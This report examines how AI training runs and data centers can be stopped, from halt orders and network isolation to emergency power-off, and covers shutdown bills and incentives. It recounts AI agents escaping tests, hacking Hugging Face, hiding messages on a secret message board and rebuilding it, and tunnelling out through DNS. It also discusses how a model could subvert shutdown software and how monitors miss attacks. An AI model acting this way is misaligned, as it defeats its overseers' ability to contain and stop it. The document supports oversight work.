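An operator can stop a model's output in under a minute with software, or cut the power to a computer room in a fraction of a second with a switch. Stopping a whole gigawatt site takes longer, mainly because one switch rarely covers all of it. The table lists the options from mildest to most drastic. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. The other times are rough estimates based on how the equipment works and on the incidents below, since operators don't publish shutdown times for AI sites.

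| Means | Who acts | Time to take effect | What keeps running | Likely damage | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order to the job | Operator or automatic monitor | Up to 35 seconds at OpenAI | Power, cooling, other jobs | None, apart from unsaved work | Minutes |
| Isolating the network | Network engineers | Seconds to minutes, if prepared | Everything inside, often including the job | None | Minutes |
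| Switching off racks | Operations staff | Minutes to hours | The rest of the site | Little, if orderly | Minutes to hours |
| Emergency power-off | Authorized person at the button | Under a second per room | Other rooms | Damaged files, some failed parts | Hours |
| Disconnecting grid and backup supply | Site electricians and the utility | Minutes with a practiced procedure, otherwise hours | Almost nothing | The same, across the whole site | Hours to days |

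### Halting the job

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests inference, meaning output from the model, the inference software checks the job's permission and rejects the request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

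This method works even if the researchers who wrote the job didn't build in a way to stop it. The delay happens because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Even in 35 seconds, a large group of AI agents can do a lot. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them together on one mathematics problem. If each wrote 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, they would produce 35 million tokens before the stop took full effect. But 35 seconds is far shorter than the delay in September 2026, when an automatic stop failed and a run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

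The 35 seconds doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's responders have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The figure also applies only to research. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have their own shutdown procedures.

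Stopping a model's output may not stop its training. OpenAI's *Control Room* lists output produced during training as part of what the system covers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to the results, so training soon runs out of material if the model can't make new attempts. In pretraining, however, a model learns from existing text and doesn't need to produce output, so a system that only refuses inference requests could leave the run going. The operator would then have to stop the run through the job scheduler.

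An ordinary program that a model has already started may also keep running after the halt order.

Restarting after a halt usually takes minutes, but it needs care. In one incident at OpenAI, a protective mechanism paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes.

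### Isolating the network

Network engineers can cut a cluster's outside connections by changing router and firewall settings or by unplugging the fibers. The cluster stays powered, and nothing breaks. The model can no longer reach outside computers, and nobody outside can use it or copy its weights.

Isolation has to be fast to prevent copying. The two-trillion-parameter model in Meta's paper takes up about 4 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so it could transfer a complete copy in a little over five minutes.

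Cutting a cluster's outside network connections won't necessarily stop a training run. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without internet access, so those runs should be little affected. A run spread across two sites would stall, because the sites could no longer exchange gradients.

Engineers also have to know every path out of the network. In the September incident, an agent used a gap in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers.

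Unplugging every outside fiber is more certain, but it also locks out remote staff. They should therefore send the halt order before anyone isolates the network, or have a colleague on site who can send it.

### Switching off racks

Most servers contain a small management computer that stays on when the server is off. Staff can use it to turn the server off remotely, ideally after the server has saved its data and closed its files. This takes a few minutes, and software can send the command to thousands of servers at once. But during the Dutch outage in July 2026, engineers took almost an hour to turn off one service's equipment, and couldn't reach all of it.

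Switching racks off by hand is slower still. At 140 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of computing hardware fills about 7,100 racks. If each rack takes one person a minute, a team of 20 needs about six hours. Opening the breakers for a whole row is quicker, but staff have to open them on both power paths.

This method lets the operator switch off one customer or one job and leave the rest of the site running. Equipment has to be restarted in the right order, though, because AI racks could overheat within a minute if they start before their coolant flows. After an outage in August 2025, Brookhaven National Laboratory first restored power by bypassing the failed UPS, then restarted the chillers and pumps.

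### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off is a protected switch, typically a red button near the door, that cuts all electricity to a computer room, including battery power. It mainly protects firefighters. In an ordinary building they can make the wiring safe by opening the main breaker, but in a data center doing so may only switch the power supply to generators or batteries. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that firefighters have no time to study wiring diagrams in an emergency.

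In a common design, the button sends a current along a control wire to the breakers that supply the room. A coil in each breaker releases a spring, which pulls the contacts apart in roughly a tenth of a second. The computers then run for only a few hundredths of a second more on energy stored in their power supplies. Chris Brown, the Uptime Institute's technology chief, said that something connected to the power registers a problem within "a fraction of a second" (FOSS Force, 2024).

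Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt as law, contains the US rules for computer rooms. It requires a way to disconnect all electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone. It also requires a similar way to disconnect the room's own cooling and close its smoke dampers, according to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018). The switch must also disconnect the UPS batteries from the equipment they supply, according to Codebook City's *National Electrical Code articles and explanations*.

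But Article 645 is optional. It lets designers use looser wiring rules, which make it easier to change the cables under a raised floor, if they install the switch and meet several other conditions. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need the switch. The 2026 edition moves the conditions to another section but keeps this choice, according to jar546, in *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*. jar546, a building official, admits to enforcing the switch for years without a single designer pointing out that they could avoid it. A liquid-cooled AI hall with no raised floor has little use for the looser rules, so its designers may well leave the switch out.

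Even a designer who uses Article 645 can omit the button for a system that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The site then needs an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff always available to guide emergency responders, smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and properly installed cables. "Business continuity" is broad enough that many AI companies could probably qualify if the local authorities agreed.

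US federal computer systems have a separate requirement, PE-10, a security control published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies to systems where a security failure would have a moderate or high impact. The organization must have a way to shut off power in an emergency, put the switches where authorized staff can reach them, and protect them from unauthorized use, according to Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*.

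NIST lets each organization decide which equipment to cover and where to put the switches. But FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, calls for switches near more than one exit, with a label and a cover to prevent accidental use, according to Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*. PE-10 generally doesn't apply to a private company that does no federal work.

Both standards deal with rooms and systems, not campuses. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a typical arrangement in which a covered button at each exit cuts all the power in one server room. At a gigawatt site with 50 halls of 20 megawatts each, people might have to press 50 such buttons in several buildings.

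### Why the switch needs a cover

People sometimes mistake the emergency power off (EPO) button for a door release, according to IEEE (2017) and TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* Boxes stacked near an entrance have also pressed it. Since 2011, the electrical code has allowed operators to put the button outside the computer room and to add guards against unintended use. Installers had long used a breakaway lock as such a guard, according to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*.

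Deliberate misuse is another reason to protect the button. In April 2007 an aggrieved contractor pressed the one at California's grid operator, which then couldn't communicate with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). The grid kept working because the operator had contingency procedures, California ISO (2007) said.

Some operators would rather have no switch. They have paid for spare batteries, generators and power paths, and pressing the switch can defeat all of them. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* describes managers as dreading the switch for this reason. EC&M reported that, in industry studies, disruptions caused by the switch outnumbered its legitimate uses by almost ten to one.

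Because real emergencies are rare, accidental activations can far outnumber them and still cause little downtime. Suppose a site has one real emergency every hundred years and one accidental activation every ten. The ratio is then ten to one, but if each accident stops the site for a day, it loses only about 0.03 percent of its time. That might be unacceptable for a stock exchange, but for a training run that restarts from a checkpoint, it's worth accepting to have a reliable way to cut the power.

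### Accidental activations

The best-documented case comes from New York's subway control center. At 9:06 p.m. on August 29, 2021, someone pressed the emergency button on one of the building's power distribution units, apparently by accident. The button, which was missing its plastic cover, cut power to all the equipment connected to that unit, according to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*.

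The grid had dipped 41 minutes earlier, but only for milliseconds. The engineering firms that investigated concluded that the dip couldn't explain the failure by itself, Bloomberg reported.

About half the trains in service stopped, stranding more than 600 riders on 80 trains. Newsday reported that many walked out onto the tracks, and that emergency crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume. Mass Transit says the incident lasted two hours and 50 minutes and blames the slow restoration of power partly on poorly organized maintenance. Bloomberg says the subway was shut down for five hours. The button worked completely within its own area, but recovery took hours even though nothing appears to have burned or broken.

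Fire protection can shut down a room without anyone pressing a button. NFPA 75, a US fire standard for computer rooms, calls for cutting power to all electronic equipment when a gas suppression system goes off, unless the owner's risk assessment shows a need for continuous power. In September 2017, maintenance work at a Microsoft data center in Europe accidentally released fire-suppression gas. The air-handling units shut down automatically, and the loss of cooling left customers unable to use some services for seven hours (Darrow, 2017, *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft’s Azure Cloud*).

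There is no public account of anyone using an emergency power-off in a large AI hall. The breakers should work just as fast there, but recovery could take longer if any liquid-cooling loops had leaked, because staff would have to refill and check them.

### Disconnecting the whole site

To shut down a whole site, people have to cut the grid supply, keep the generators off and disconnect the batteries. The utility can cut the grid supply quickly. At about 2 p.m. on October 22, 2007, a wildfire briefly knocked out two high-voltage lines in Southern California, and the grid operator ordered the local utility to disconnect 300 megawatts of load. The load was back by 2:25, according to California ISO's *SoCal Fires Trigger Transmission Emergency* (2007), so the order, disconnection and restoration together took no more than about 25 minutes.

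The time needed for work on site depends much more on preparation. It might take five or ten minutes if electricians are already there and the procedure has been practiced, but could take most of a day without a practiced procedure. Staff in Daejeon needed about ten hours to finish shutting down while a fire burned.

Opening the breakers can also keep a site off. Electricians routinely padlock breakers open while they work on equipment, so nobody can restore the power by mistake. The same locks would prevent a training run from restarting automatically, because someone would have to remove them deliberately.

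### A planned ramp-down or an abrupt cut?

Suppose an operator wants to shut down a site whose computers draw 1,000 megawatts. In a planned ramp-down, staff save checkpoints, halt jobs in batches over ten minutes or more, and turn off the racks while the coolant is still flowing. In an abrupt cut, everything loses power at once.

An abrupt cut is harder on the hardware than a planned shutdown, though probably not disastrous. Chips stop producing heat the moment they lose power, so losing the cooling at the same time does little harm. Files can be damaged more, because the computers have no chance to close them, and TechTarget warns that this can extend the downtime. Some old disks and power supplies also won't start again. The site has about 510,000 chips, at 72 per rack. If one in a thousand needed attention afterward, technicians would have about 500 to check or replace. Some of these would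 probably have failed after a planned shutdown too, since cooling down and restarting stresses equipment.

An abrupt cut is mostly a problem for small grids. Batteries at the site can spread the drop over time, but they would have to be large. To turn an instant 1,000-megawatt stop into a steady ten-minute decline, they would have to absorb an average of 500 megawatts, or about 83 megawatt-hours in total. A one-minute decline would need only about 8 megawatt-hours, but in both cases the batteries would have to absorb the full 1,000 megawatts at first.

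Staff are usually safer with a ramp-down, because opening a switch under heavy load can create an electric arc that burns or kills anyone close to it. After a ramp-down, the breakers carry little current and everyone has had time to leave the halls. Codebook City also advises mounting a computer room's disconnect so that the person using it stands out of the "blast path". In a fire or an electrocution, cutting the power immediately is safer, because people are in danger for as long as the wiring is live.

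The choice between an abrupt cut and a shutdown with warning matters most to other customers of a shared site. Ten minutes' warning lets well-prepared customers switch to computers elsewhere, but it isn't enough time to copy a large database. An abrupt cut takes all of them offline at once, as happened to the banks in London. A site that only trains models has no such customers, so its operator has less reason to wait.

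Staff can halt a dangerous model's job first and then spend ten minutes ramping down the rest of the cluster. They need to cut the power abruptly if the halt command fails, or if they no longer trust the software that reports whether it worked.

### Is there software between the person and the breaker?

The milder methods nearly always depend on software. A halt order goes through the software that schedules jobs or grants permission for inference. Network isolation usually goes through the routers' settings, and remote shutdown of racks goes through the servers' management computers. An AI system that could alter any of these might be able to block the order.

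In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its controls during a cybersecurity test. It compromised part of the company's internal research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞. A new model can also reach OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure without breaking in, once the company's staff start using it in their daily work.

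Bugs can disable control software too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes a monitoring tool that overloaded Kubernetes, the software OpenAI uses to manage jobs on its servers. Within four minutes, the Kubernetes control plane, which sends commands to the servers, was down in most of the company's large clusters. Engineers identified the problem within minutes, but the outage lasted three hours. A shutdown command sent through Kubernetes during the outage might not have reached the servers.

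OpenAI designed Control Room so that if it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the inference software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. A model therefore couldn't keep itself running just by crashing Control Room. The design would be less useful against a model that could change the inference software or give its own job a valid permission.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward". It rates data-center-level controls, such as kill switches for chips, as technically ready. It gives software controls its lowest rating and warns that they may be easier to subvert. But the paper concerns governments enforcing a halt on companies, which is harder than a company stopping its own job.

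A hard-wired emergency switch trips the breaker through a button, a wire and a coil, so it works the same way whatever the servers are doing, and no computer has to approve or pass on the order. Many modern sites also let staff open breakers from a screen. This is faster across a large campus and keeps people away from electric arcs, but it relies on software, so a dependable shutdown also requires the wired switch.

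Engineers have to choose how the wired switch behaves when its wiring fails. If the breakers open when they receive a current, a broken wire can go unnoticed until someone presses the button and nothing happens. If they open when a current stops, a broken wire shuts down the room at once. Data center operators have good reason to prefer the first design, since it causes fewer accidental outages. But that design depends on regular tests, and a complete test cuts power to a working room.

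## Who can order a shutdown, and how long does the decision take?

A company can stop its own AI systems whenever it chooses. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must act. No US federal law specifically lets officials stop a dangerous training run, though a bill from July 2026 would. Grid operators can cut a data center's power during a shortage, but not because of what its computers are running.

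### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published its rule for pausing suspicious model activity in August 2026, a month after its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first suspicious sign. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

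Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour could pass between the first sign and the decision to stop. Halting the model's output then takes up to 35 seconds. The monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing as generating the model output it checks.

The most useful part of the rule is that the activity stops if responders still have doubts after 30 minutes. They don't have to show that a model is dangerous before they pause it.

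OpenAI wants to rely less on people, and told House Democrats in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who had led the request for information, released the letter on September 2. Casar (2026) dates it August 31 and calls it "insufficient", partly because OpenAI withheld its logs of the hack. Goryachev (2026) says in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that the letter also describes the 30-minute window. Reuters doesn't mention the window, but OpenAI described it in posts published in August.

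### Two real alarms that took longer

On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI escaped and reached an outside chatbot, and the automatic stop failed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reported, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape, but they took about two and three-quarter hours. They may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, though this isn't clear from OpenAI's public explanation.

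The Hugging Face hack took far longer to stop, because people saw early signs without understanding them. Agents first got unauthorized internet access on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. On July 4 the agents overloaded a software service they had been using as a secret message board. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

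The agents built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face the following week. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorized access. According to Casar, about 700 agents had taken part in the attack by then, and OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

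### Pausing by choice

In response to the hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also paused because of early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

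After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its November statement gives the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1. The public learned of the pause about five days after it began. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

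OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with better alignment training instead. The decision permanently ended a large training run, which none of the accidents in the earlier sections did.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic temporarily stopped some of its training, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026).

A company that pauses voluntarily can restart whenever it chooses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves enough time, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If an outside body had to approve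 that documentation, a company under pressure would find it harder to restart too early.

### Two bills in Congress

On July 23, 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let the government order a shutdown.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the order can stop | Training, internal use and deployment | Deployment and possibly internal use, but not training |
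| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control |
| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit given |
| Appeal | Administrative hearing. Courts can't block the first order before a final one | Petition within 48 hours, decided within five days. The order stays in force |
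| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million per day |

Only the FRONTIER Act could stop a training run or allow an order before an incident has happened. The secretary could issue the first order quickly because it needs only a preliminary basis. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any models trained on it, so a company couldn't avoid it by renaming the model or making small changes.

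The FRONTIER Act covers a disaster caused by a model only if the model gives substantial help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. An official might lose time deciding whether a new kind of danger fits this list.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model and cut off its users, and the government would check that they had obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require that ability or that check. A shutdown order could take hours to have any effect if the company has no practiced way to carry it out.

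Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act could start with slowing a model down and go as far as a full shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records. That would help investigators, but it would also let the company restart the model if it ignored the order or the government lifted it.

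The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware points out that an event like the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test, wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. This is a serious gap because the bill's sponsors cited that hack, among other incidents.

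The fines may also be too small to deter the largest sites. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the roughly 510,000 chips at a gigawatt site would rent for about $37 million a day, more than either bill's basic daily fine. But the FRONTIER Act's fine could add up over several violations, and executives can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense.

Congress could combine the strengths of both bills, but it would have to edit them first. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to suspend a frontier developer's work over imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it.

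In early September, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Goryachev. Neither bill appears to have become law since. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even with a new law, an official would have to be willing to use it. Condon quotes President Trump saying in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

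### Powers that governments already have

The US government has already caused a company to take models offline quickly by using a law written for another purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

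The White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI, according to a New York Times report described in oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. If that is right, a government can act almost as fast as a company once it has decided to. But the June controls restricted who could use the models, and there is no sign that they stopped any training.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). This power applies to models on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't let the Commission stop a training run in Indiana. The EU's AI Office doesn't publish whether the Commission has used this power.

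### What grid operators can do

When electricity runs short, a grid operator can tell customers to use less power or none, which is called curtailment. Large data centers are obvious first candidates because cutting off one can save as much power as cutting off a city.

PJM, whose grid includes Northern Virginia, asked federal regulators in August 2026 to let it cut power to some new data centers before it uses its existing programs for reducing demand. The proposal covers new sites of 50 megawatts or more that haven't built or otherwise secured their own supply by June 1, 2027. PJM would pay them for the interruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Existing sites, including the largest AI campuses running today, would be exempt. The proposal gives owners of new campuses a reason to build their own power plants.

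Texas has a related law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, for sites that can draw 75 megawatts or more. Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator orders rolling blackouts. In an emergency, the operator can also require large sites with enough backup generation to start their generators or reduce their demand. As in Virginia, a site running on its generators can keep computing.

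None of these powers depends on what the computers are running. PJM's proposed registry would list each large site's location, power draw and supply, but not its computing jobs. If PJM had enough electricity but cut off a site because of a dangerous model there, it would exceed the purpose of its curtailment rules, and the owner would have a strong case against it. If there were also a shortage, PJM could lawfully cut off that site along with the others, but would have to let it draw power again when the shortage ended.

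A utility could still help with a shutdown that someone else had the authority to order. In the simplest case, a data center's owner would ask the utility to disconnect the site.

### How long each step takes

The table puts the known times side by side. Some are targets or legal limits, while others come from real events.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Stopping a model's output after a halt order at OpenAI | Up to 35 seconds |
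| Issuing an alert after a suspicious sign | 30 minutes (OpenAI's target) |
| Ruling out a false alarm | Up to 30 minutes |
| Taking down a model at the White House's demand, June 2026 | Under 90 minutes allowed, reportedly |
| Detecting and stopping the September 20 escape | About 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Deciding a company's appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act | Up to 5 days |
| Reporting an incident to the government under the same bill | Up to 15 days |
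| Recognizing and stopping the activity behind the Hugging Face hack | 54 days |

Thirty minutes gives a person who has just been woken up little time to read through thousands of agents' messages. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 agents would write 1.8 billion tokens in that time, and an unblocked connection could carry five complete copies of a two-trillion-parameter model out of the building. OpenAI's responders can safely spend 30 minutes checking only if other safeguards keep the model contained in the meantime.

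Neither bill sets a deadline for the government to decide. An official who already had good evidence might sign an order within hours, but one who first learned of the problem from a company's incident report could need weeks.

Governments currently depend on companies for most of this evidence. Casar and other members of Congress sent OpenAI their questions on August 10 and got an incomplete answer three weeks later. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot.

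### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each worth $3 an hour, so a pause costs $300,000 an hour. Suppose also that a real incident would cause $1 billion in damage and that pausing would prevent all of it. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile when

*p* × $1 billion > the cost of the pause.

A 30-minute pause costs $150,000, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has even a one-in-6,700 chance of being real. A two-week pause costs about $100 million, so the chance needs to be above 10 percent. This is a good reason to pause first and investigate afterward, as long as someone reviews the evidence before extending the pause.

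The calculation leaves out some important reasons against a shutdown. A company may fear losing its lead more than it fears the cost of idle chips, and cutting the power at a shared site could also stop a hospital's computers. It also leaves out a reason for a shutdown, which is that a model that escapes for good could do far more than $1 billion in damage.

The number of false alarms also matters. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff get 100 false alarms a day. Pausing the whole cluster for 30 minutes after each one would add up to 50 hours of pauses a day, while pausing only the flagged session would interrupt almost no work.

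A company could make its monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more real incidents, and monitors already miss many. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 in all ten. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitor may perform differently on ordinary misbehavior.

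### Who gets the blame?

An engineer who stops a training run by mistake causes a loss that the company can measure the same day. If the shutdown prevents a disaster, colleagues may never be sure that one would have happened. Staff who worry about their careers therefore have a reason to wait for more evidence, even when waiting is too risky for everyone else.

OpenAI's rule should help with this problem, because an engineer who pauses a run after 30 minutes of doubt is following company policy. The rule works only if managers accept the false alarms that come with it. If the first engineer to pause a large run by mistake is punished or passed over for promotion, the next engineer will probably look harder for a reason to call the alert false.

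Responsibility is less clear when different companies own the model and operate the site. For example, Amazon operates the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic. Anthropic can presumably halt its own jobs, but it would need Amazon's staff to open the breakers. Companies in this position should agree in advance on who can order a power cut and who pays if the cut is a mistake.

Government officials have a similar incentive to wait, since a company that loses $100 million to a mistaken order will complain loudly. Compensating companies for such losses might make officials more willing to act and companies less likely to resist. PJM proposes to pay the data centers it curtails. But compensation could also reward a careless AI developer, so it should probably be limited to shutdown orders that turn out to have been unjustified.

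### Should the trigger be automatic?

Automatic triggers act quickly at any hour, and they don't depend on a person who may hesitate to order a shutdown for fear of hurting their career. A working automatic stop would have prevented nearly all of the delay in September.

But the automatic stop in September didn't work, and people who expect an automatic stop to work may pay less attention. Monitoring also has to cover the right jobs. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning when the Hugging Face hack happened, but it wasn't running on the tests involved.

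A hacker or a misbehaving AI agent could also feed false alarms to an automatic shutdown trigger, either to stop other people's work or to make staff ignore the next alert. If many sites used the same faulty detector, they could all shut down at once, much as data centers in Virginia disconnected from the grid together in July.

Automatic responses are best suited to events that are easy to recognize and can be handled with little disruption. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now automatically stops a job if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. There is no legitimate reason for those models to be online, and a false alarm interrupts only one job. Judging whether a model is deceiving its developers is much harder, so the automatic response to suspected deception should be limited to a short pause while people investigate. People should still decide whether to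 cut power to a shared campus, except when a fire or similar emergency leaves no time.

OpenAI's stated plan is broadly similar, with different responses for different levels of severity, though the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

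## Does the record of accidents show that an emergency shutdown would work?

The record of accidents only partly shows that an emergency shutdown would work. Accidents show that a single data center can stop, and its operator should be able to stop it far more reliably than an accident can. But they are very weak evidence that anyone could stop every site able to continue a training run, or contain a model after its weights have spread.

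An optimist might argue as follows:

1. Small causes, such as a bad cable or a failed pump, stop data centers.
2. People acting on purpose can do whatever accidents do.
3. Stopping the sites stops the training run.
4. Stopping the run removes the danger.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true. The claims about data centers are fairly well supported, but the claims about the run and the danger are true only in some situations.

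### Do small causes stop data centers?

The record suggests that an emergency shutdown would sometimes work. A voltage dip of 3 milliseconds led to a 15-hour outage in the Netherlands, and a mistake in draining cooling towers halted trading at CME. But we know about these cases because the backup systems failed too. In the Virginia disconnection of July 2026, most of the data centers presumably kept computing on backup power. A list of outages leaves out nearly all the times a squirrel, cable or pump caused a fault without stopping anything, so it makes data centers look more fragile than they are.

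Accidents also happen at random times, so someone who needs a site to stop on a particular day can't rely on one. If a site has a 21 percent chance of an outage in a year, the rough figure from the operator surveys, its chance on any given day is about one in 1,500.

The claim may be truer of some AI sites than of the cloud data centers in most of these reports. The AI chips at Fairwater, near Atlanta, have no generators or UPS, so a short grid failure would probably be enough to shut them down.

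### Can people do on purpose what accidents do?

Spare equipment protects a site against random failures, but not against a person with the keys and wiring drawings who turns off both the main unit and the spare. In the earlier example, the backup sequence worked 97 times out of 100, so a grid failure would stop the site only 3 times out of 100. An electrician who opens the breakers for the grid, the generators and the batteries can stop the site without relying on the backup sequence to fail.

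Operators can also choose the time, warn the grid operator, get everyone out of the halls first and leave the site off afterward.

The accident record includes a few deliberate shutdowns, since staff often have to turn off equipment to save it. These shutdowns are better evidence than the accidents themselves, but their results are mixed. Google's engineers in the Netherlands needed almost an hour to turn off one service's equipment, and staff in Daejeon needed about ten hours to finish shutting down during a fire. At OpenAI in September 2026, an automatic stop failed altogether. The equipment did not make a shutdown impossible in any of these cases. The delays in Daejeon and at OpenAI seem to have come from poor preparation and people acting too late, and companies can improve both with practice.

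Accidents are an even weaker guide to emergency shutdown if the data center's owner doesn't want to stop. The people with the keys and the drawings then oppose the shutdown, so a government has to bring its own electricians or threaten penalties.

The accident record is also weaker evidence if the AI system works against the shutdown, because no data center accident has tested a shutdown against software that looks for another way to continue. When a cable breaks, nothing in the building tries to get around the break. But when OpenAI's agents lost their secret message board in July 2026, they built a new one.

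### Does stopping the sites stop the run?

The accident record shows that an emergency shutdown would work if the job runs at one site and nobody restarts it elsewhere. Shutdown gets harder as more sites are able to continue the job, and in those cases the accident data can be badly misleading.

Suppose ten sites could continue a run. Each is down 1 percent of the time, or a little over three and a half days a year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten are down at a given moment is

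0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If the sites had been running since the Big Bang, they would all have been down at the same time for a total of about four thousandths of a second.

The number is this small only because the calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, so it doesn't show that a simultaneous shutdown is impossible. If one faulty software update took down all ten sites for a single hour each century, they would be down together about a hundred trillion times as often as the calculation predicts. A shutdown order from the company that runs all ten sites is also a common cause, and people can issue it whenever they want.

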